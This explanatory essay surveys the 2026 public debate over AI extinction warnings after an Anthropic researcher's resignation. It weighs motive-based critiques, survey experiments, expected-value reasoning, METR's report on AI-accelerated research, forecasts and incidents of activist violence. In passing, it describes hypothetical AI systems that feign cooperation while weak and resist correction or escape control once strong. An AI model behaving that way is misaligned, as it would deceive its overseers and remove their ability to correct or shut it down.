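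Years passing without a catastrophe are weaker evidence than either side tends to assume. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe by 2036 at 0.1% and someone like Hubinger puts it at 10%. The sceptic then gives a 99.9% chance of reaching 2036 safely, and the other gives 90%. A person who started out thinking each estimate equally likely to be right, and who learned only that 2036 had arrived safely, should raise their confidence in the sceptic's estimate from 50% to about 53%. Yudkowsky and Soares run a greater risk of being proved wrong, because their claim allows no exceptions. It would be false if somebody built a superintelligence with present methods and people could still correct it years later.

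## The view that the warnings serve the people who issue them

People who dismiss a warning by motive ask what the speaker stands to gain from it. After Coxon resigned, critics on the left and the right both did this. They often ran together four claims that need different evidence:

- The warnings advertise the product, since a machine that could kill everyone must be very powerful.
- They lead governments to adopt rules that favour large firms.
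- They draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing.
- They express the ideology of a small movement.

The view that the warnings serve the people who issue them can be a claim about intentions or only about effects. Marcus thinks a decade of talk about extinction has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, but he thinks at least some of those companies really believe the danger exists.

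### Advertising the product

Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. He meant criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its technology but replaces the excitement with dread. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw connects the idea with an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta impresses investors by claiming that its technology is extraordinarily good at making people buy things, so a critic who warns that Meta can control minds is repeating the company's sales pitch.

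Vinsel was complaining about critics, but in 2026 people accused the companies selling AI. Townhall's *Jensen Huang Calls AI Doom 'Complete Nonsense'* (2026) reports that Huang, the head of Nvidia, asked an investment conference two days after Coxon's thread, "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" The journalist Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, called apocalyptic statements a tried and tested way for the industry to build market hype and influence regulation. Some of her readers had asked what an industry could possibly gain by saying it was working towards human extinction. The technology critic Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise urged readers not to trust the industry's account of where the technology is going.

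The best answer to Tenbarge's readers is that investors want powerful systems, and a system that could end civilisation could presumably also do ordinary office work such as accounting. Marcus says that venture capitalists put in billions more every time someone shouts that AI will kill everyone. But investment also grew because the models improved and companies sold more of them, and Nvidia and Meta have attracted enormous sums while telling people not to panic. Someone would have to compare what investors do after a warning with what they do after a demonstration of a new capability to separate these causes. The little evidence from September doesn't support the claim that warnings work as marketing. Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* reported that anxiety over AI contributed to a fall in stock markets on the Monday after Amodei's essay, though one day's trading proves little.

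Private messages are a better guide to intentions than public statements. If the warnings were advertising, executives should be calmer in private than in public. Coxon, who wrote in his thread that "This is not a marketing stunt", said they were less calm in private. Emails that came out through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI also count against the marketing claim. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost certainly no, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email seems to express real fear, but Altman was already starting to treat that fear as a reason to start a company.

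### Rules that favour large firms

Sacks relied on ordinary economics when he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking regulatory capture. A safety audit costs a small company a much larger share of its income than it costs a big one. A ban on publishing powerful models for anyone to download would remove free alternatives to the big companies' products. Amodei also wants government help with competition law, which normally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. These measures could benefit the big companies even if everyone involved were sincere about the danger.

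The most useful evidence is how companies behave when a legislature is considering a specific law. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license powerful models. A month later *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047, although it covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Anthropic gave the amended bill lukewarm support. This record suggests that most of the large companies have wanted light rules more than rules that keep competitors out. But a firm could want both, and a size threshold exempts a small company only until it grows.

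Critics on the left suspect the companies of wanting too little regulation. Aya Ibrahim is a senior fellow at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry. In IT Brew's *AI threats and risk are changing how we see the technology*, she describes corporate calls for pacing and third-party controls as mainly a way to get rid of responsibility. She also says recent incidents suggest that many of the people building AI treat basic security, such as control over who and what has access to a system, as an afterthought. An essay in Flux similarly argues that a company sacrifices much less by drawing attention to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm it is doing now.

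Sacks's theory predicts that companies will push for binding rules, while Ibrahim's predicts that they will prefer arrangements they control. Amodei has done some of each, admitting outside evaluators voluntarily and later proposing legislation. The details of that legislation, especially who would have to comply and whether evaluators could publish findings that embarrass the companies, will be more informative than his request for it.

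### Attention drawn from present harms

The distraction claim had respectable supporters well before Coxon. A 2023 *Nature* editorial told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and *Big bang, low bar* discusses the editorial at length. A House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it added that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts the committee's view and adds an objection from the global South. Kenya had suffered misinformation campaigns before large language models existed, and wealthy countries that rank extinction as the most important risk may overlook people suffering now.

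In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, the journalist Bode (2026) applied the charge to the September coverage. He thinks the deadlier reality is that American regulators no longer function. He wrote that the news generally left out the words "fascism", "corruption" and "deregulation", while companies were using automation to deny people health care and weaken organised labour. He considers the idea of extinction by software completely unsubstantiated, but he accepts that criminals or hostile states could use AI to develop biological weapons or attack a power grid, and that some of the alarm about automated hacking is genuine. Tenbarge's list of neglected harms includes pollution, disinformation and software that makes fake nude images of real people.

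The case for the distraction claim is that attention is limited. A legislature has only so many days and a newspaper only one front page. Present harms have victims who can testify, and often have known remedies, but a vivid story may get more attention for reasons unrelated to its importance. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that thought experiments make superintelligence easy to talk about, which doesn't mean that the greatest risk lies there. This can happen without the companies planning it. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 article in which Vinsel complained that academics who condemn technology's harms tend to study the latest hyped inventions instead of the ones that are hurting people.

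Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract readers. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruited through the survey platform Prolific in samples balanced for gender and ideology. The first, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. The third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

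Participants in three of the four groups read five headlines, each with its opening text. One group's headlines were all about threats to humanity's existence, another's about harm that AI does now, and a third's about AI's benefits. The fourth, a control group, read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers.

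Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, the researchers asked how likely AI was to cause each one or be capable of causing it, which they called *capability*. They realised this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately about its *likelihood* within the next ten years and its *impact* if it occurred. In the third, they used all three measures. Across the experiments, they also measured other things, including support for AI regulation and willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI development.

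The table shows the effects of the existential headlines. A positive number means people who read them gave a higher rating. The P value is adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many produces some apparent effects by chance. Researchers usually want the adjusted value to be below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect in points | Adjusted P |
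|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability for existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability for existential risks | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability for existential risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability for immediate risks | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability for immediate risks | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability for immediate risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
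| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The existential headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they did not consistently reduce concern about anything else. Only the −0.42 result supports the distraction claim. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the third experiment didn't reproduce it. The figures for the third experiment imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a large fall in concern is unlikely but a small one remains possible.

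In the third experiment, all four groups rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones and more within AI's capability, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. That is strange if an existential risk means a catastrophe for all of humanity, so people may have interpreted "significant" loosely.

These results are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and that worrying about extinction uses it up. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. But participants answered in one sitting and could rate every risk highly without having to choose between them, whereas a committee that spends a morning on extinction has less time for fake nude images. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction.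 It treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals but considers the question open for funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

Someone could test the institutional version by counting hearings, articles and research grants in the months before and after 8 September 2026. The test should use absolute numbers as well as shares, because the number of articles about deepfakes could rise even as their share of AI news falls, if alarmed newsrooms assign more reporters to AI.

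### The warnings as ideology

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, invented the acronym TESCREAL. The letters stand for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward to technology that takes people beyond their present limits. Rationalists try to improve how they reason, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future.

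DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper as an explanation of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most mental work, became a dominant goal in AI research. Gebru and Torres trace the motivation for this goal to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. They argue that the movement to build AGI has kept many of the eugenicists' prejudices, harms marginalised groups and concentrates power, while using the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They want researchers to work on systems with defined tasks, for which it is possible to develop safety protocols.

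Their main target is the ambition to build such a machine, but their argument also applies to many people who fear it. Someone who believes that superintelligence will decide the fate of the universe can easily come to expect either paradise or extinction. In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the distinction between enthusiasts and doomers is less clear than it seems. He thinks the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, and that these men now seem to believe it themselves. He was dismayed that journalists assumed the people making the technology must know best. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

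This argument has some force, because longtermism makes even tiny risks look enormous. Suppose ten quadrillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save ten billion lives on average, more than everyone alive today. Anyone who accepts that arithmetic has a reason to work on preventing extinction, however unlikely it is. But the arithmetic only affects how much a given probability matters and can't raise the probability itself. Someone with no interest in future generations would still care about a 10% chance of dying within ten years.

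The origin of an idea is also a poor test of whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed much of modern statistics, were eugenicists, but their methods work. A better test would be whether people outside these movements also worry about extinction. The survey of 1,580 AI researchers that Alexander cites suggests that they do, though the researchers may have absorbed ideas from the movements. It would also help to know whether people usually become worried before or after they join.

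### The claim that non-profits arranged Coxon's resignation

On the political right, the ideology claim became an accusation of conspiracy. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) quotes Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates non-profits. The day after the thread, Thayer wrote that he suspected a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" meant to help Democrats impose heavy regulation on the industry. He and others pointed to the timing of the *Wall Street Journal* article and to the first three people who promoted the thread: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The fourteenth person to promote it worked for Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz funds. A Moskovitz foundation gave Coxon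 a scholarship of about $20,000 in 2022.

Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter, sets out the case that Sacks made on the *All-In* podcast and adds details about funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, associated with the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended grants in 2025 of $516,000 for Encode AI and over $2 million for the AI Futures Project. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, in which Moskovitz took part. The newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's post.

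The AI researcher Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, offers a milder version of this view. He considers Coxon's fear heartfelt and his technical skill real, but sees him as a long-time doomer who went to work for the AI companies and then picked his moment, with his network's help. He notes that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, has for years encouraged people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within.

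These facts make it likely that some advocates knew about the thread in advance, and Coxon has said that he consulted people. But the facts don't show that anyone recruited him or told him what to say. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he made his decision alone and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. The article does support Goertzel on one point, because Coxon read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and so was worried before his career began. But it also describes behaviour that would be odd for someone on a mission. A friend once tried to persuade him to give up pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, and he carried on. A former colleague remembered him as a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety.

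One of Coxon's own statements did more damage to his credibility. The Fox News presenter Bret Baier asked him whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, and he replied, "Not at all". Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* describes a later investigation by Pirate Wires, a publication that covers Silicon Valley. The investigation relied on two people familiar with the matter and an email in which a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September. If the report is right, his answer was misleading, or at best true only of the decision to resign. That is a reason to be careful with what he says about his own publicity, but a much weaker reason to doubt what he said about his colleagues' fears, which Hubinger confirmed. The firm's clients are also unlikely to be conspiring together, since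 they have included both Yudkowsky and Gebru, who disagree about nearly everything to do with AI.

Other attacks were false. Marcus, who rejects Coxon's conclusion, listed some of them two days after the thread:

- People had lied about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic, possibly because an AI-generated profile of him was wrong.
- A widely shared thread had called him a Democratic operative without real evidence.
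- Someone had described him as an entry-level employee, although he had already spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

Commentators across the political spectrum said that Coxon had worked at Anthropic only briefly. Jordan Schachtel wrote on X that it was less than two months, citing a photograph of Coxon at a conference in July. Townhall repeated the figure, and Tenbarge, writing from the left, gave about six weeks, or "at most a few months". Coxon himself says it was four months. The difference hardly affects his warning, which was about what people at both Anthropic and OpenAI believed, because he had spent most of his AI career at OpenAI.

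### President Trump's "hoax"

President Trump made the most sweeping accusation in a series of posts on his social network, Truth Social, on 14 September. NDTV's *SICK Conspiracy* quotes him as saying that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX", and complaining that Amodei was pretending to be a "perfect little angel". According to Outlook India, he compared the fear of AI to what he called the "Global Warming Scam" and accused Democrats of promoting it. He also called himself the "Hoax Buster", and *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) uses the phrase to introduce an article on how personal he had made the debate.

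A hoax is a deliberate deception, so this version requires that the speakers don't believe their own warnings. That is hard to reconcile with Altman's 2015 email, and even harder to reconcile with the fact that some people lost money by speaking. Goertzel notes that Coxon left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested. Trump also asked why AI firms would want regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The question is fair, but it assumes that regulation would hurt these firms, which contradicts Sacks's theory that it would make the leading ones stronger.

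Trump's position was less absolute than the posts suggest. CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* reports that he repeated the word "hoax" in a call to a technology conference the same day, but added that "we have to be a little bit careful" and act prudently. The same article describes a bipartisan bill that would require that people be able to turn off every AI model. The investor Brad Gerstner accused those issuing warnings of "hyperbolic scare tactics" that hid a political agenda. Hindustan Times reports that China also dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering".

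### People with no product to sell

The simplest reply to the marketing and capture claims is that the warnings are older than the companies. Good, Vinge and Bostrom had published theirs before OpenAI existed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky never worked for the leading developers, and others left those companies in order to speak. Fortune groups Coxon's departure with those of Hinton, Leike and Sharma. Hindustan Times adds Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for the research organisation METR and then warned that "we may not survive this".

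This rules out the idea that marketing departments invented the fear, but companies can still exploit it. People who leave the companies can also gain from issuing warnings. Leike moved to Anthropic, a competitor of the company he had criticised. According to Goertzel, Coxon told *TIME* that he hopes to do public work like that of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, so his fame has been useful to him. Authors who never joined a company still have books to sell and non-profits to fund.

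Another reply is that warnings may hurt companies more than they help. Customers want products that obey instructions, employees may leave a company that says its technology could kill them, and voters may demand restrictions. The September warnings led the president, who controls federal policy, to insult Amodei. Opinion polls would be needed to measure how much the warnings damaged public trust. If the damage was large and lasting, the warnings could have been marketing only if executives badly misjudged their effect.

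### Testimony and argument

A speaker's motives matter more when listeners have to rely on the speaker's word. When Coxon says what his colleagues fear in private, most people have only his word for it, so his motives are relevant. Yudkowsky's argument that a system with almost any aim would resist correction is equally good or bad whoever makes it. Hubinger's figure of 10% falls in between. He can give reasons for it, but nobody can calculate the number from them, so a listener who adopts it is mostly trusting his judgement.

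A suspect motive makes a warning weaker evidence, by an amount that can be calculated. Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real. An honest insider would warn about it 90% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it weren't, so hearing the warning should triple the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, which raises the probability to 25%. If the insider instead profits from alarm and would warn 90% of the time in either case, the warning carries no information and the probability stays at 10%. Proof that every executive was lying for money would therefore remove a reason to believe in the danger, but it wouldn't be evidence that AI is safe.

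The same test applies to reassurance. Huang sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, and Gerstner invests in technology companies, so both have reasons not to want a slowdown. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* argues that talk of doom inflates the industry's claims, but it gives Coxon the benefit of the doubt because extreme worry "is not a sign of being wrong".

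Few people can check an argument about machine learning, so most have to decide whom to trust. They have more reason to believe statements that go against the speaker's interest, such as Hubinger's admission that his employer has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, and claims that outsiders can verify. If embedded evaluators can examine a company's systems and publish what they find without its permission, the public will depend less on the character of the people who work there.

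## The view that alarm is the right response

People who think alarm is justified argue that engineers made aeroplanes and nuclear reactors safer largely by studying crashes and meltdowns, but nobody would be left to study an extinction. They conclude that people would have to get superintelligence right the first time, without having tested their methods on a superintelligent system.

Some of the people building AI also see a serious risk. Hubinger's estimate is more than 10%, and Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Campaigners often point out that few passengers would board an airliner if its engineers gave it a one in ten chance of crashing. The comparison makes the AI estimates seem more reliable than they are, because aircraft engineers have test data and crash records, while AI researchers rely mostly on judgement.

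Waiting for better evidence has its own risk. Bostrom argued that a system may cooperate while it is weak and resist once it is strong, in which case the decisive evidence could come too late to use. In his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Yudkowsky argued that people will also get no clear signal beforehand that makes it socially acceptable to act.

### How large the probability has to be

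The usual argument for alarm is based on multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 10% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 800 million lives. A 1% chance is an expected loss of 80 million, more than the roughly 60 million people who die each year from all causes. So someone who thinks Hubinger's estimate is ten times too high still has a reason to count AI among the world's worst problems, even if they give no weight to future generations.

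But the size of a danger doesn't settle what to do about it. A precaution is worth taking if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *r* is the share of that risk the precaution removes, *L* is the loss and *C* is the cost of the precaution in the same units. Suppose a one-year pause would remove a tenth of the risk. If *p* is 10%, the pause saves 80 million lives on average. Suppose also that superintelligence, if it went well, would prevent half of all deaths, so that a year's delay costs about 30 million lives. The pause is then clearly worth it. If *p* is 1%, it saves 8 million lives, costs 30 million and is a mistake. The break-even point is just under 4%.

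In September 2026, Lincoln Square noted that much of the debate after Coxon's thread was about the exact odds, with estimates of 3%, 10% and a coin toss. With these invented figures, a pause is justified at 10% but not at 3%. But *r*, the share of the risk a pause would remove, matters just as much, and nobody has a good estimate of it. If a pause removed only a twentieth of the risk, the break-even point would roughly double. If it allowed a more careless developer to take the lead, *r* would be negative and no value of *p* would justify the pause.

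Philosophers have a further objection to this kind of reasoning. Suppose a stranger demands your wallet and says that if you refuse, he will use magic to kill a trillion people. He is almost certainly lying, but however small a probability you give his threat, he can name a number of victims large enough to make handing over the wallet seem worthwhile. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and philosophers call the willingness to pay *fanaticism*. A similar calculation can support the opposite policy, since an enthusiast can multiply a tiny chance of paradise by trillions of future lives and conclude that every month of delay is a disaster.

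This objection works against someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion and justifies alarm by counting people who don't exist yet, but it is weak against someone who thinks the chance is 10%. Homeowners insure against fire, though the chance that a given house burns in a given year is well below 1%. The argument for alarm is sound only where people can give reasons for their probability, so it still depends on the four premises.

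### Degrees of alarm

Yudkowsky and Soares hardly need the arithmetic, because they put *p* close to 100% if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. They want an international ban because they think a slower race would end the same way. Their claim is conditional, so someone could accept all of it and still have a low P(doom) if they were confident that governments would impose the ban in time.

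Members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, put the chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction at 10% to 30%, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026). The Hungarian magazine calls this view unremarkable among AI safety researchers but far from a consensus among scientists in general. The group also fears what happens if alignment succeeds, because a few people, or even one, could then command the world's only army of superintelligent machines. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which humanity avoids both outcomes.

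Kokotajlo, who runs the project, has described an informal poll that helps to explain why he doesn't expect companies to slow down on their own. At a talk, he asked roughly a hundred people how far ahead of its competitors a company would be when it fully automated its own research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were that it would be three months ahead and would give up one month. A show of hands is weak evidence, but about 40% of the people polled worked at leading AI companies.

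Campaigners want other people to act on their alarm. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, called his appeal of September 2026 "Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything". Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, wants an international treaty that stops such development until it is safe to continue. She criticises people who share her fears but work for AI companies. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she told Shapira in a June 2026 interview, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She also criticised Yudkowsky in the interview. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, evidently disagrees with her about working there. The disagreement is about whether careful employees do more to make a company's systems safer than to help it race its rivals, and neither side has much evidence.

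### METR's report on Anthropic

In May 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have begun to speed up AI progress but that it was "too early to tell". On 5 November METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published a report on this question. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) dates the investigation from 12 August to 29 October. Four METR researchers examined the test scores of unreleased models, data on computing power, staff surveys and internal documents, and interviewed about 15 key employees.

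The main measure was an index that Anthropic uses to combine scores from many tests into a single number. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years' progress in one. Its overall judgement was more cautious. METR thought that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

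METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. Taken literally, that means AI was responsible for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9 years of progress that Anthropic was making each year. People still directed the research and mostly used the models as assistants.

The report has several weaknesses, most of which METR pointed out itself. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look fast. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that in quick Slack polls, staff using the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive,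 but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

The estimate also depends on unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz thinks the finding is right but concedes that the released models alone would fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, a possibility that only the unreleased models rule out.

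Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the public version. The full report was about 100 pages long, and METR says the company cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the cuts made them harder to check. But he thought the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

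If METR is right about the acceleration, McCandlish's second reason is a good one, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. A report that left out the evidence but said Anthropic's models were doubling its rate of progress could please investors as much as it frightened anyone else. A sceptic quoted by Mother Jones said that the report "is missing too much". Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full version.

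Some critics doubt that METR can be independent of a company whose cooperation it needs. METR's *Featured Research* states that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered one author a job during the project and that the author declined. But METR has criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusions. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said in November that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration in AI development.

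OpenAI gave a better reason for caution later that month, when it published richer data about its own research. On a measure similar to METR's, it found only a small increase in the rate of progress, although many of its employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. Anthropic may have pulled ahead, or one of the two measurements may be misleading.

Even a confirmed doubling would not settle the most important question, whether the acceleration will cause further acceleration. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one and multiplies by 1.9 every year, three years would bring about 12 years of progress at the old rate. If each year's addition to the pace is instead half the size of the last, three years would bring just under seven, and the pace would level off at 2.8 times the old one. A single year of data cannot distinguish between these two cases. METR saw no bottleneck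 that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view had changed several times during the project and it was not confident.

### The statements of November 2026

The AI Futures Project reacted within weeks. "I am scared, sad, and angry," wrote Kokotajlo, who now expected the intelligence explosion in 2027. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his most likely date for an AI that surpasses people at every part of AI research from around 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland felt "very worried" that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. The team gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, and called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

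Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, was speaking for himself when he gave three days of lectures and an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel summarised his view as a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases him as giving a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. Christiano thinks people would probably lose control during a rapid intelligence explosion and that companies' risk assessments might not detect it. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until security and alignment have caught up.

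Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", by which she meant that this follows if a trend continues. She expected systems at the end of such a process could easily defeat humanity in a conflict. She also said the debate urgently needed far more concrete evidence, and better evidence.

These are serious people, but their three statements are not independent evidence. Kokotajlo's team named the METR report as the biggest influence on its new forecasts, Cotra works for the organisation that wrote it, and she and Christiano are married. Mother Jones found that even most people who fear AI takeover thought extreme risks were still a few years away. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He wrote on 19 November that such systems might or might not arrive within a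 year.

The alarmed and their critics may also disagree less than they seem to. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, one of the three critics at Mechanize who had complained of unfalsifiable stories. They disagreed most about the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at about 20%. They agreed that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan. They also disagreed about how well future systems would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that present ones mostly seem nice.

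### Alarms that come too early

Eleven months before Kokotajlo was scared, sad and angry, his group had moved its forecast for superintelligence to a later date. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that an update at the end of December 2025 changed the date to 2034. Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. The headline of Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026) means that AI is not developing fast enough and the end of the world must be postponed.

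Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes. But when a forecast moves back by several years and then forward again in under a year, outsiders can reasonably conclude that nobody knows the date to within several years. This weakens the case for any particular deadline but not the case for preparing, since a wide range of possible dates includes early ones.

Raising the alarm still has a real downside. Christiano's estimate of one in three leaves a two in three chance that no such system appears within the year, and if none does, many people will remember only that he was frightened. Kokotajlo runs a greater risk of this because he expects superintelligence in 2027. Mowshowitz sensibly warns people on his own side against plans that would take too long if superintelligence arrives in 2027, and against plans that would fail if it doesn't.

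### Rivals who will not stop

Coxon's thread frightened Senator Cruz, but he called a pause "an impossible endeavor" because China would not join it. If there were going to be killer robots, he said, "I'd rather they be American killer robots." One reply is that a superintelligence nobody can control would not be American in any useful sense. If the danger is the same whoever builds it, the US gains nothing by building it first. Cruz's argument is much stronger if AI can be controlled, or if a Chinese developer would be more careless than an American one.

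Christiano thinks poor security undermines the argument for racing China. If the leading companies cannot protect their models from theft, China can take whatever they build, and an American lead won't last. But he also thinks poor security makes slowing down harder, because a company that held back a dangerous system for safety might have it stolen.

Some alarmed people agree with Cruz that an ordinary treaty won't happen. The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, which wrote a risk assessment for the US government in 2024. Jeremie Harris told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that a treaty is "a non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to make a deal only after an AI accident that kills many people. Even then, he said, nobody has the technology to confirm that China has stopped. The brothers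 want the United States to prepare ways to enforce a deal in advance.

A global treaty on AI would probably depend on verification. Training the largest models takes enormous data centres full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but better algorithms steadily reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. Patel reports that Kokotajlo and Erdil both thought the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a global treaty later.

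### Violence

Critics also worry that someone who believes 8 billion people are about to die might decide that killing one executive to save them is justified.

This has already come close to happening. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to stay inside their San Francisco offices after a threat that it linked to a man formerly associated with Stop AI, a protest group. In April 2026 San Francisco police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Federal prosecutors charged him and alleged that he had also threatened OpenAI's headquarters and was carrying a document about the danger of extinction from AI.

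PauseAI condemned the attack on Altman's home. It said the suspect had joined its public chat server but had no role in the organisation. Stop AI said the man in the earlier case, one of its founders, had assaulted a member and renounced non-violence. It said it had expelled him and warned the police and the AI companies.

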